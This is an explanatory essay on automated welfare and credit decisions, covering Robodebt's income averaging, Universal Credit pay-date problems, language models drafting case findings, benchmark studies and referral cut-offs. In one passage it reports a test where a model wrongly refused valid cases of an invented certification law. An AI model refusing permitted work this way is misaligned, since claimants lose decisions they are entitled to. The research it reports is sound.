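| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
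|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | 2,000 | 0 |
| Averaged earnings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit paid | 0 | 600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | no claim | 90 |
| False debt | 0 | 510 |

Earnings of 1,000 would reduce the benefit by 60 per cent of 850, which is 510. The software calculates that the person was due only 90 a fortnight, and over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to 6,630. The scheme could also add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the demand to 7,293.

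Nobody in this example has given false information. The employer did pay 26,000, and the person was right to declare no earnings while out of work. The error comes from the period the employer reported for the wages. If the employer had reported that the job lasted 13 fortnights, the software would have spread the wages over only those fortnights and found no debt. But employers could give the whole financial year instead.

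Under these rules, averaging gives the right total for someone who is on benefit all year and always earns between 150 and 1,150 a fortnight, provided that the agency offsets apparent overpayments against apparent underpayments. Within that range, each extra dollar earned reduces the benefit by 60 cents, so it doesn't matter which fortnight the dollar falls in. Most problems arise when averaging assigns wages to fortnights when the person was out of work. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, analysed government data and found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income, according to ANU Reporter. Many people were on benefit for only part of the year. Whiteford writes in Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unreliable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A student who graduates in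 November and starts work in December receives both benefit and wages in one tax year.

### Who had to prove what

The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found that the department had previously treated a mismatch between tax and benefit records as a reason to look at the file (overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). Each year its staff reviewed about 20,000 cases with large discrepancies and a high likelihood of overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the discrepancy, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.

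Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt. The letters could concern wages from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

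Even a careful answer could cause a debt. The website showed people their employer's name and the total they had earned, and asked them to confirm the total. Many did, because it was right, but nothing warned them that the software would then spread it over the whole period. The software also averaged the wages of people who had not replied because they had moved house and never saw the letter. Officials could have expected this, because only about 40 per cent of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had been through the online process, or 99,404 recipients, had debts based on averaging.

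The department had planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years, and by late 2016 it was sending 20,000 notices a week. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of the class action in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. It recovered about $751 million from roughly 381,000 of them.

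### Why the debts were unlawful

In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with a law based on actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts because of the problem the lawyers had raised, but the department kept using averaging.

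In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income. Two months later the government conceded a case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for a recipient, Deanna Amato. According to Information Age, the Federal Court said in its order that no material before the decision-maker could support the debt, so the conclusion that Amato owed it was "irrational" in the legal sense.

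The Federal Court and two later inquiries differed on how much officials knew. When the court approved the first class action settlement in 2021, the judge called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew it was unlawful. In 2023 the Royal Commission, which obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman during an investigation in 2017. It cleared the other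 four of corrupt conduct.

The government cancelled the debts and refunded what people had paid. It also paid $112 million under the first settlement, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The government had promised that the budget package that introduced the scheme would save $1.7 billion over five years.

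Automation is only partly to blame for this. In 2015, staff ran a version of the scheme by hand that also raised debts from tax data when people did not reply. But the software let the department apply the method to far more people than its staff could have reviewed, and it removed the step where a compliance officer might have noticed that someone had worked for only half the year.

### Universal Credit and the double payday

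Universal Credit has almost the reverse problem, because it takes each month's wages as they arrive without smoothing them. Entitlement depends on earnings in an "assessment period", which starts on the date a person first qualifies and lasts one calendar month. The dates stay fixed throughout the claim. HMRC supplies the earnings figures automatically from employers' payroll reports, and the software reduces the award as earnings rise.

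Suppose a parent's assessment periods run from the 28th of each month to the 27th of the next, and her employer pays her on the 28th. In 2020, 28 May was a Thursday, so her employer paid her that day. But 28 June was a Sunday, so her employer paid her early, on Friday 26 June. Both salaries fell in the period from 28 May to 27 June, and the next period had none.

Say she earns £1,000 a month and could receive up to £1,500 in Universal Credit. The software ignores the first £300 of her earnings and deducts 63 per cent of the rest, which was the rate at the time. She gets £1,059 in a normal month, £429 for the period with two salaries and £1,500 for the one with none. Over the two months she gets £189 less than usual, because she can use the £300 allowance only once. She also has to pay the rent out of £429 without necessarily knowing that a larger payment will follow.

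Human Rights Watch's *Don't Fear the Machines, Fear the People Running Them* (2020) describes a sales assistant with three children whose award fell from £1,024 in September 2019 to £471 in October. He relied on a food bank, which could not supply nappies. The government resisted a change for years, arguing that it would need expensive human intervention and undermine the aim of automation.

In June 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had to solve the problem for people with regular monthly salaries. The Department for Work and Pensions accepted the ruling, and that November it changed the regulations so that it could count one of the two salaries in a different period. Amos Toh, the Human Rights Watch researcher who studied the system, notes in Columbia Journalism Review's *When automation in government services fails* (2023) that the ruling did not cover other pay cycles.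 A worker paid every four weeks has 13 paydays a year but only 12 assessment periods, so at least one period must contain two. Moving one salary to the next period does not help much, because that period would then contain two.

The department could average a steady four-weekly wage over the year, which would make payments easier to predict. But if the job ended in March, averaging would delay the extra help until long after the wages had stopped. A shorter period would let payments rise sooner when income falls. Predictability matters more while the wage is steady, so a system could average the wage until the employer reports that the job has changed or ended.

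### A family of five counted as one

A record can also be accurate in every field and still disadvantage someone because of how the designers defined a term. Jordan's World Bank-backed Unified Cash Transfer Program uses 57 indicators to rank households by poverty. One is household size, since a larger family needs more money, but it counts only Jordanian citizens. Jordanian women cannot pass citizenship to a husband or children on the same terms as men, so Toh explains that a family of five with a Jordanian mother and a foreign father could count as a household of one.

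Suppose a program divides a household's income by its number of members. A family of five with an income of 300 dinars a month has 60 dinars per person. If the program counts only the mother, the family appears to have 300 dinars per person, five times as much. Jordan's actual formula is more complicated, but Toh found that these families had more difficulty qualifying or received payments too small for their needs.

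The citizenship records may be correct, so better record-keeping would not fix this. Someone has to decide whether "household" means the people who eat together or only the citizens among them. A government might defend the narrower definition as a way to reserve public money for citizens, but the Jordanian mother is a citizen too, and she has to feed all five people from whatever she receives.

The program also excluded any household with a car less than five years old. A woman in one of Jordan's poorest villages told Toh that the family car had "destroyed" them. They often could not afford petrol, and used the car mainly to carry water and firewood where there was no reliable public transport. The Jordanian agency refused to release the full list of indicators. The 70 interviews Toh's team conducted are good evidence of how the definitions can exclude people, but not of how many families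 lost money.

### The case for data matching

These failures do not show that agencies should go back to asking people for everything, because people forget things, misread questions and sometimes lie. A Swedish government commission estimated in 2019 that faulty or outdated information accounted for about three quarters of the money wrongly paid out in benefits. An agency that already has someone's wage records can save that person a form and correct an honest mistake before it leads to a debt.

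Under Working Families Tax Credit, introduced in 1999 and one of the British tax credits that came before Universal Credit, claimants forecast their earnings for the year ahead, and many of the forecasts led to overpayments. Universal Credit uses monthly payroll data, which removes the need to guess. The department also promised that automation would give claimants their full entitlement and increase take-up. The early results on accuracy were disappointing. Griffiths reports that 9.4 per cent of Universal Credit spending in 2019/20 was overpaid, the highest rate for any benefit.

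Data matching can also reach people who would never have claimed. A parent may not know that a benefit exists, or may be too ill after a birth to fill in forms. The Dutch child benefit system avoids much of this problem by preparing an application from the birth record. Sweden has fully automated its general child allowance since 1979. The allowance is a fixed amount for every child under 16, so the agency needs to know the child's age and who has custody, but not anyone's recent earnings. Toh favours such universal benefits over programs that try to identify the poorest households. Universal benefits cost more because they also pay families who could manage without them, but they depend on far fewer facts that an agency could get wrong.

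How reliable the data should be depends on what the agency will do with them. If a mistaken match leads the agency to offer someone a benefit, the mistake may waste a letter or some public money. If it leads the agency to claim a debt, someone with little money may pay because they cannot prove that they owe nothing. An agency can reasonably use imperfect data to invite a claim, but it should confirm the data before demanding repayment.

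### Making room for people who do not fit

The most direct remedy, and the most expensive, is to have a person check each mismatch before it affects anyone. If each check took two hours, the 866,857 reviews the Australian department planned would have needed about 1.7 million hours, or roughly 1,000 full-time staff for a year. But the department did not need to check them all, because its staff had already reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies, which had probably yielded most of the recoverable money. It also did not avoid the staffing cost, since it later had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries when the online system failed.

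Agencies can also show people their data before deciding. *The Automated Welfare State* contrasts Robodebt with Swedish student aid, where case officers explained differences in yearly income and let students correct wrong information immediately. Robodebt showed people the yearly total, but they needed to see the figure the software would use, such as "you earned $1,000 in the fortnight ending 14 March", and what would happen if they confirmed it. Most people would know whether they had worked that month.

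This takes time, and an agency still has to decide what to do when nobody replies. Silence may mean that the person agrees, or that the letter went to an old address. Universal Credit claimants can see a statement of their award a week before the payment, which helps with budgeting but leaves little time to get an employer to correct a payroll report. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called for plain-language explanations and for contact by phone and in person as well as online. It also recommended that agencies publish the rules their software follows so that independent experts can examine them.

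A "does not fit" option on each important question would let people say that none of the listed answers describes them. If 4 per cent of 100,000 applicants chose it and each case took a caseworker 15 minutes, the agency would need 1,000 hours of caseworker time. It would also learn which answers were missing from its forms. However, the option only helps people who can see a problem. It would not have helped the Australians who confirmed their yearly earnings, because the total was a valid answer to the question.

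Free-text fields give people more room to explain their circumstances. Lawyers at Sweden's Social Insurance Agency insisted on them because, unless the law prescribes a form, the agency must accept an application even on a piece of blotting paper. But free text usually takes a case out of the automated process, so designers put most of the fields behind an extra click. Enqvist quotes an agency lawyer who said that an open field can also confuse people, who wonder what else the authority wants to know.

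Since 2022 the agency has also used software that looks for likely mistakes before a parent signs an application for temporary parental benefit. If the risk of a mistake seems high, the parent sees a suggestion to check the details but can still submit the form unchanged. The agency expects this to reduce errors considerably. A parent in an unusual situation might change a correct answer to make the warning go away, so the agency should check whether the revised answers are more accurate.

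Even when people explain their circumstances, staff or software may miss what they say. In a 2019 review of partly automated sickness benefit cases, the agency found that information in free-text fields or attachments had been overlooked in 9 per cent of the cases. Some of this information contradicted the medical certificate or gave different dates for the illness. Some showed that a claimant needed rehabilitation, which the agency has a legal duty to coordinate, but nobody had acted on it.

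## Using language models to judge case files

Claimants often explain their situation in a free-text box or an attached letter. A language model can use these explanations, unlike coded rules. It can also compare them with a vague phrase such as "serious or complex", which a programmer would first have to replace with a list or a number to write a coded rule.

The billing code for the patient with rheumatoid arthritis does not show whether she can hold a saucepan, but her specialist's letter might mention that she cannot manage buttons and that her daughter helps her in the mornings. A model that has the letter and the text of the frailty exemption can connect her trouble with buttons to the statute's reference to dressing, although nobody wrote a rule about buttons. A bank could use a model in the same way on the self-employed plumber's file, which has three months of low income and a note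 about a broken wrist. The result can look much like a caseworker's judgement, and people disagree about whether an organisation should treat it as one.

### From documents to a draft finding

In a typical design, software turns scanned documents into text, and the model lists the relevant facts with their page numbers. A search program then looks for passages in the policy manual that relate to the case. It usually cuts the manual into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selects the chunks whose numbers are closest to those for the question. The model receives the facts, the selected passages and written instructions, and drafts a finding with citations. Engineers call this combination of search and drafting retrieval-augmented generation. A caseworker checks the draft and decides the case.

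Errors can enter at every step. The scanner may read 80 hours as 30. The manual may put an exemption in one chapter and its exceptions in another, and the search may find only the exemption. Citations help the caseworker catch such errors, but an accurate citation can still support a wrong finding. Suppose the draft classes a man as frail because his surgeon wrote, on page 14, that he could not dress himself. The surgeon wrote that a week after an operation, and on page 31 a doctor notes that the man has gone back to work as a roofer. A caseworker who checks only page 14 will find the surgeon's statement there and will probably approve the draft.

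Some current assistants help caseworkers look up policy rather than draft findings. In May 2026 Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that builds technology for public services, announced the SNAP Policy Navigator with the AI company Anthropic. SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, is the main American food assistance programme. The tool connects Anthropic's model Claude to federal, state and county policy. Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026) gives the example of a caseworker asking how a change in a client's income affects the benefit. The caseworker still has to read the file and know what to ask. The partners also plan tools that review eligibility documents, which would involve the model much more directly in the decision.

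The Medicaid work requirement is pushing states in the same direction. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026) reports that six state agencies had committed to using AI tools for it and 21 more were considering them. Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy, the Stanford researchers who did the analysis, think language models are well suited to finding specific facts in a scanned payslip or a clinician's handwritten notes, as long as uncertain cases go to staff. They consider assessing medical frailty riskier because it is more subjective. They wrote before the court blocked the federal impairment test, but the phrase "serious or complex" is still in the statute and is no easier to apply.

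### Georgetown's four experiments

In 2024 researchers at Georgetown University tested whether language models could handle the policy side of this work. Their report, Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, covers SNAP and Medicaid rules in seven states. Scores in the first two experiments run from 1 to 5.

| Task | Models | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Answer eligibility questions without supplied documents | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o | Current and specific to the state: 4.1–4.3; complete: 2.8–3.0; relevant: 4.3–4.6 |
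| Summarise rules from official manuals (228 answers) | GPT-4o | State averages for accuracy: 4.2–5.0; completeness: 1.7–3.2; relevance: 2.6–4.4 |
| Fill in a template of SNAP rules for three states | GPT-4o, with and without manuals | Without manuals, no income or asset limits correct; with manuals, nearly everything correct |
| Write code that decides who must register for work under SNAP in Georgia | GPT-4o, with three styles of prompt | Partly correct with detailed instructions, incorrect with the other two |

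The low scores for completeness matter most, because a claimant who reads an accurate summary that omits an exemption may conclude that she does not qualify. An answer scored 5 for completeness if it covered everything the question asked for in detail, and 1 if it gave no details. The two people who scored the answers were not experts in the states' policies, so small differences between scores mean little.

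A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the right manual. When asked for Georgia's SNAP eligibility criteria, GPT-4o began its list with being aged 53 to 59. It had apparently taken this from a passage about work rules and presented it as a requirement for everyone. In the template experiment, the document collection lacked the passage on how long a Georgia household keeps its benefit before it must renew, but GPT-4o still gave a value, which was wrong.

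The researchers expected better results on the coding task if they split the work into a summary, an outline and then a program. But the model dropped conditions along the way. Its outline exempted every carer from registering, without checking whether the person cared for a child under six or someone incapacitated, and the finished program did not run. The bankruptcy teams had lost exceptions in a similar way when law students handed flowcharts to programmers.

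Other tests from that year had similar results. Twelve teams built prototypes in a challenge that Georgetown co-organised. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network Showcases Twelve Generative AI Experiments for Benefits Policy* reports high error rates for public chatbots and better answers when teams supplied policy documents. In *Rules as Code vs. ChatGPT*, Perron and Logie (2024) compared ChatGPT with their own hand-coded version of Canada's legal definition of "navigable water". The coded version was accurate, while ChatGPT made significant errors.

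All of these models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model can do. A better model might detect and report that the Georgia passage is missing, but it still could not supply a rule that the collection did not contain.

### How newer models perform

The best evidence on recent models and SNAP comes from Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a set of 459 questions that a claimant might ask. Policy experts approved about seven criteria for a good answer to each, and a model's score is the share of criteria it meets. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in October 2026, at 77 per cent. Models did particularly badly on questions that depend on the procedures of a state, county or local office, because these procedures are often not in any public document.

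In the original study, published that June, models averaged 28 per cent when they had to answer at once. Web search raised this to 33 per cent, and the chance to ask the claimant follow-up questions raised it to 53 per cent. With both, the average was 58 per cent. These results suggest that a system for drafting findings should let the model ask for facts missing from the file, through the caseworker if necessary, rather than only read the file once. One weakness of the benchmark is that another model does the grading. Its grades matched the experts' on 81 per cent of a sample of criteria.

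More recently, models have had trouble with rules that contain nested exceptions, such as "claimants must work, unless they are in treatment, unless the treatment is purely preventive". Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules like this, including an invented law on certifying spacecraft. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases correctly and wrongly refused the other seven. The researchers reran those seven cases ten times each, and all 70 answers were wrong. Adding instructions aimed at the mistake cut the wrong refusals to four but produced 20 wrong approvals, so accuracy fell from 90 to 65 per cent.

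By April most of the errors had gone, although the model's name had not changed and nobody had announced an update. An agency that had tested its system in March would have been running a different one in April without knowing it. Simpson and his co-authors work for Aethis, which sells a rival product in which a model helps to write the rules and conventional software applies them. That commercial interest is a reason for caution about how they chose the tests, but the product's design is sensible for precise provisions. For example, a model can find the hours on a payslip, and a line of code can then check whether they add up to 80.

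The practical value of such a tool depends on how well caseworkers do with it. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. Those without a chatbot got 49 per cent right, and those whose chatbot was right at least 96 per cent of the time got 76 per cent. Wrong suggestions made caseworkers less accurate. On the 35 questions where some participants saw one, accuracy was 38 per cent without a suggestion and about 19 per cent with a wrong one. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong, so the trial measures how caseworkers respond to advice of a given quality and does not depend on any particular model.

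The trial grew out of a real assistant, which the company Nava built to answer only from vetted sources, link to them, and say it does not know when a question is out of scope. It answered 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and 76 per cent of a sample that the researchers also asked as open questions. The second figure is probably the better guide to its accuracy in practice, because clients' questions do not come with four possible answers. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers. About 65 per cent of those with access used the chatbot. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and use declined over time.

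Case notes are harder for language models than policy questions, and the closest evidence comes from child welfare. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), Moon, Habib and colleagues worked with a large Canadian agency to see whether language tools could follow cases through their notes. The tools could signal progress or a departure from the usual course, but they missed the cases that called for discretionary judgement grounded in social work training, where staff would most have wanted help. None of these studies tested loan files, so a bank would need its own evidence.

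### Why give a model the grey cases

Supporters can point out that a model can process every page of a 300-page medical file, which a caseworker with 20 minutes cannot read, and that it does not tire over the day. The 600 doubtful frailty claims in the earlier example would take caseworkers 200 hours, while sick people wait. If an agency keeps the model and its instructions the same, two similar claimants should also be more likely to get similar answers than if two caseworkers decided their claims.

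Experiments with judges support part of this argument. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The model followed precedent and disregarded sympathy, whereas the defendant's character had swayed the judges to a limited extent. In another experiment, which Eric Posner described in an April 2026 lecture, judges who had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, but the models made none (summarised in University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). Some lawyers already want judges to consider using models for interpretive work in real cases, a view that *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) describes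 and criticises.

However, a researcher can only count mistakes in cases that have a right answer, and a grey case may not have one. Posner compared the models to law students, who also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. Ignoring sympathy helps to prevent favouritism, but it is a mistake when the sympathetic detail shows that a rule gives the wrong result, as with the amputee whose form recorded no foot problems.

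### What better models may fix

Small changes in wording can change a model's answer. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five models advised whether to break a contract when a more profitable deal came along and the other side could receive full compensation. Telling Claude Opus 4.1 to act as the client's attorney made it 24 percentage points more likely to recommend breaking the contract, but the same instruction made Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less likely to recommend it. An agency that tells a model to "act as an experienced caseworker" may therefore be making it stricter or more lenient without having checked which.

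A model's mistake, like a programmer's, can affect every similar claim. Suppose 20 caseworkers share 10,000 claims a year, of which 200 involve severe migraine. If one caseworker wrongly believes that migraine can never be "serious", about ten people suffer. If a model makes the same mistake, all 200 do, and the model may simply repeat it when asked for a second opinion. Asking a different model gives only partial protection. Simpson and colleagues tried four model set-ups on 20 difficult insurance cases, and three of the set-ups failed on the same case. However, an agency that discovers a model's mistake can search for every affected claim and reopen it, which is much harder when the mistake is one caseworker's private belief.

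The reasons a model gives in a draft may not be the ones that produced it. A model might be influenced by a letter's poor spelling and then cite an appropriate paragraph of the manual. Posner argued that models acting as judges write plausible legal arguments, but that it is unclear whether those arguments explain the result. Caseworkers rationalise too, but persuasive reasons from a model are especially dangerous when a busy caseworker takes good writing as a sign that somebody has thought the case through.

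These are all performance faults. Later models may be more consistent, make fewer mistakes and give reasons that more accurately reflect how they reached their answers. An agency should judge a model by testing the version it intends to use.

### Who is entitled to choose

The models in the contract experiment also disagreed in a way that greater ability would not settle. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9 per cent of cases, yet every model correctly calculated the point at which breaking it became profitable. Rizner, who works for a legal software company, suggests that the models differ in their norms, with some treating a contract as a promise and others as an option to perform or pay. Lawyers have argued over these two views for more than a century.

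Similarly, one model might apply a strict standard for "serious" and another a generous one, even if both assess the medical evidence soundly. An agency that switched supplier to save money could then change who gets health insurance without any official having decided to, although Congress left that choice to the health secretary.

A legislature could remove the legal objection by passing a law that lets a model decide, but the question of who answers for the result would remain. Posner said of cases where two outcomes are equally defensible, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." The claimant who loses such a case is owed someone who will defend the choice and can be persuaded to change it.

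Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it could accurately predict what a good human judge would decide, because it would reach the prediction through correlations such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. The argument is strongest when a decision passes judgement on a person's conduct, as in a criminal trial. It has little force when the question is whether a payslip shows 80 hours of work. A sick claimant may also reasonably prefer a correct answer this week to a properly reasoned one months later.

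Officials can avoid much of the problem by setting the standard before the model reads any files, and publishing it. A state's Medicaid director could decide that anyone who needs help with dressing on most days counts as impaired. The model would look for evidence of that need in each file, and the director would be accountable for the standard. A bank's credit committee could do the same for "stable income". Some files will still not fit any such standard, and those need a person who has the authority to decide them and has read more than the model's draft.

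### Testing the drafts

A designer can start by changing details that should not matter. They take a real file, remove anything that identifies the claimant, and make several versions with a different name, a different order of documents, or "can't do buttons" in place of "impaired fine motor function". The finding should be the same for every version. The designer should also change details that do matter and check that the finding changes accordingly. Gosciak and colleagues included both kinds of question in their trial. In most, the client's age or gender made no difference to the right answer. But an older client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, while a younger one without a disability could not.

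The same method can test the stated reasons. If the draft cites page 14 as the basis for its finding, the tester deletes page 14 and runs the file again. The finding may stay the same because other pages also support it. If no other page does, page 14 was not the real basis for the finding.

Running the same file ten times shows how much of the result is chance. If 12 files out of 200 get different findings on different runs, the findings for those 12 claimants would depend on chance. Consistent answers can still be wrong, as the 70 identical failures on the spacecraft law showed. The agency should keep the test files and rerun them after any change to the model, the instructions or the manual. It should also rerun them every month, because a supplier may update a model without notice.

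The right answers are harder to establish. Many tests compare the model with a single answer key, which makes little sense for grey cases. It is better if several experienced caseworkers decide each file separately. Suppose five of them review 100 files and agree on 70, split four to one on 20, and split three to two on 10. A model that always gave the majority answer would match any one caseworker on about 92 files. Testing it against that person's answers alone would therefore count about eight disagreements between caseworkers as model errors.

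The tester should look for the model's mistakes in the 70 unanimous files. Caseworkers can share a bad habit, so someone with legal knowledge should also check a sample of their answers. In the other 30 files, the tester should check whether the draft presents both sides or hides the doubt behind a confident finding. Policy writers can also use these files to find gaps in the manual. If the caseworkers split because the manual does not say whether help from a relative counts, a senior official can settle the point for everyone.

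## Setting cut-offs and choosing which cases a person reviews

An organisation whose staff cannot read every file has to choose which ones they will read. A state can divide frailty claims into those it can decide from its records and those it cannot, but a statistical score places every applicant on a continuous scale, so the organisation has to choose both a cut-off and the range of scores around it that a person should review. The arithmetic is clearest in lending, because a bank can put a price on both wrongly approving a loan and wrongly refusing one.

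### From a chance of default to a decision

Suppose the bank would earn €600 on the self-employed plumber's €8,000 loan if the plumber repays, and lose €5,400 after recoveries if the plumber defaults. If p is the predicted chance of default, the bank's average profit on loans like this one is 600 × (1 − p) − 5,400 × p, which simplifies to 600 − 6,000p. This is positive when p is below 10 per cent. One default cancels the profit on nine repaid loans, so the bank breaks even when one borrower in ten defaults.

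For any gain g and loss l, the bank should approve the loan when the chance of default, p, is below g/(g + l). The cut-off therefore depends on the terms of the loan as well as the borrower. If a guarantor reduced the possible loss to €2,400, the cut-off would rise to 20 per cent, and an applicant with a 15 per cent chance of default would get the loan.

The formula works only if the predictions are right on average, so that about eight in every 100 applicants with a score of 8 per cent go on to default. If a recession raises that number to 12, the bank expects to earn €120 on each of these loans but loses €120 instead.

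### When it pays to refer a case

The bank can also refer an application to a loan officer, which costs €60 per case. The officer refuses 60 per cent of the applicants who would default, but also wrongly refuses 20 per cent of those who would repay. On average, a referral earns 0.8 × 600 × (1 − p) from approved applicants who repay, loses 0.4 × 5,400 × p on approved applicants who default, and costs €60. The average net gain per referral, in euros, is therefore 420 − 2,640p.

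| Chance of default | Approve | Refuse | Refer to an officer who catches 60% | Refer to an officer who catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | €420 | €0 | €341 | €292 |
| 8% | €120 | €0 | €209 | €79 |
| 10% | €0 | €0 | €156 | −€6 |
| 12% | −€120 | €0 | €103 | −€91 |
| 20% | −€600 | €0 | −€108 | −€432 |

Referring beats approving when 420 − 2,640p is more than 600 − 6,000p, or p is above about 5.4 per cent. It beats refusing when 420 − 2,640p is more than zero, or p is below about 15.9 per cent. The referral band lies between these two figures. Below it, so few applicants default that the officer does more harm by refusing good borrowers. Above it, so many default that the loans the officer approves no longer cover the losses and the cost of the review.

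If the officer catches only 30 per cent of defaulters, a referral is worth 420 − 4,260p. It beats refusing only when p is below 9.9 per cent, and it beats approving only when p is above 10.3 per cent. No applicant meets both conditions, so the bank does better with a single cut-off and no officer.

A review can add most at the 10 per cent cut-off, so that is a good place to test its value. There, good borrowers bring in an average of €540 per application (0.9 × 600) and defaulters cost the lender the same amount (0.1 × 5,400). The better officer avoids 60 per cent of the losses and gives up 20 per cent of the gains, a benefit of €216 before the €60 cost of the review. The weaker officer's benefit is only €54, which does not cover that cost. An officer who tossed a coin would refuse good and bad borrowers equally often, so the benefit would be zero.

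This calculation assumes that the officer's error rates are the same at every value of p, which is unlikely. An officer who sees a high score will probably refuse more good borrowers as well as more defaulters, and this can make a review look useful when it adds nothing to the score. Suppose 500 applicants each have a 4 per cent chance of default and another 500 each have a 20 per cent chance. An officer who simply follows the score, approving the whole first group and refusing the whole second, catches 100 of the 120 defaulters (83 per cent) and refuses 400 of the 880 good borrowers (45 per cent). The gap of 38 points is almost as large as the better officer's 40.

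Referral helps only if the reviewer knows something that the score doesn't already reflect, for example that a plumber's broken wrist has healed and a signed contract starts in May. To find out whether its officers have such information, a bank has to compare their decisions among applicants with similar scores.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

Computer scientists have studied a general form of this problem since C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. A model with a "reject option" can withhold its answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) states Chow's rule, which is to withhold the answer whenever the probability of the most likely one falls below a set threshold. If a wrong answer costs €100 and a referral costs €20, the model should answer only when its answer is at least 80 per cent likely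 to be right. A higher threshold reduces errors among the answers the model gives, but sends more cases to people.

In this simple form, the rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. A bank that used the 80 per cent threshold would refer everyone with a default risk between 20 and 80 per cent and approve everyone below 20. It would lose an average of €300 on each loan to an applicant with a 15 per cent risk.

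Chow's rule also applies the same penalty to every referral, which makes sense only if the reviewer is equally good at all kinds of case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer", where the referral rule accounts for the reviewer's strengths, weaknesses and extra information. In their example, a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment should normally pass such cases to a doctor, but not if the doctor is even worse at recognising them. They tested the idea with simulated decision-makers because data on real ones were hard to obtain.

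*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right, provided that all mistakes are equally bad and referral carries no penalty. If the model has a 70 per cent chance of being right about a case, the case should go to a reviewer with a 90 per cent chance, but not to one with a 65 per cent chance. The paper's method also trains the model and the referral rule together, so that a model of limited capacity can concentrate on the cases the expert handles badly. In a benefits office where caseworkers understand self-employment well but often misread foreign pensions, the model would specialise in pensions.

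Madras and colleagues add that if reviewers are biased against a group, a less biased model should probably refer fewer of that group's cases. This protects people from a prejudiced decision but gives them less chance to explain their circumstances to a person. A benefits agency that knew its staff were prejudiced would do better to address the prejudice than to send those staff fewer cases.

These methods assume that a reviewer is always free. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) drops that assumption. It describes a system that keeps each person's or model's workload within a long-run limit while learning, as it assigns cases, who is good at which ones. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the demands on experts in another way, by cutting the number of expert opinions needed to train a referral system.

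*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the delay each referral causes to later cases. Its method adds the cost of that delay to the cost of the review, so it refers fewer cases as the queue grows. If one more referral would cause €100 worth of delay for other loan applicants, the effective cost of an officer's review rises from €60 to €160, and the referral band shrinks from 5.4–15.9 per cent to 8.3–12.1 per cent. An applicant with a 7 per cent risk would then see an officer on a quiet day but be approved automatically on a busy one.

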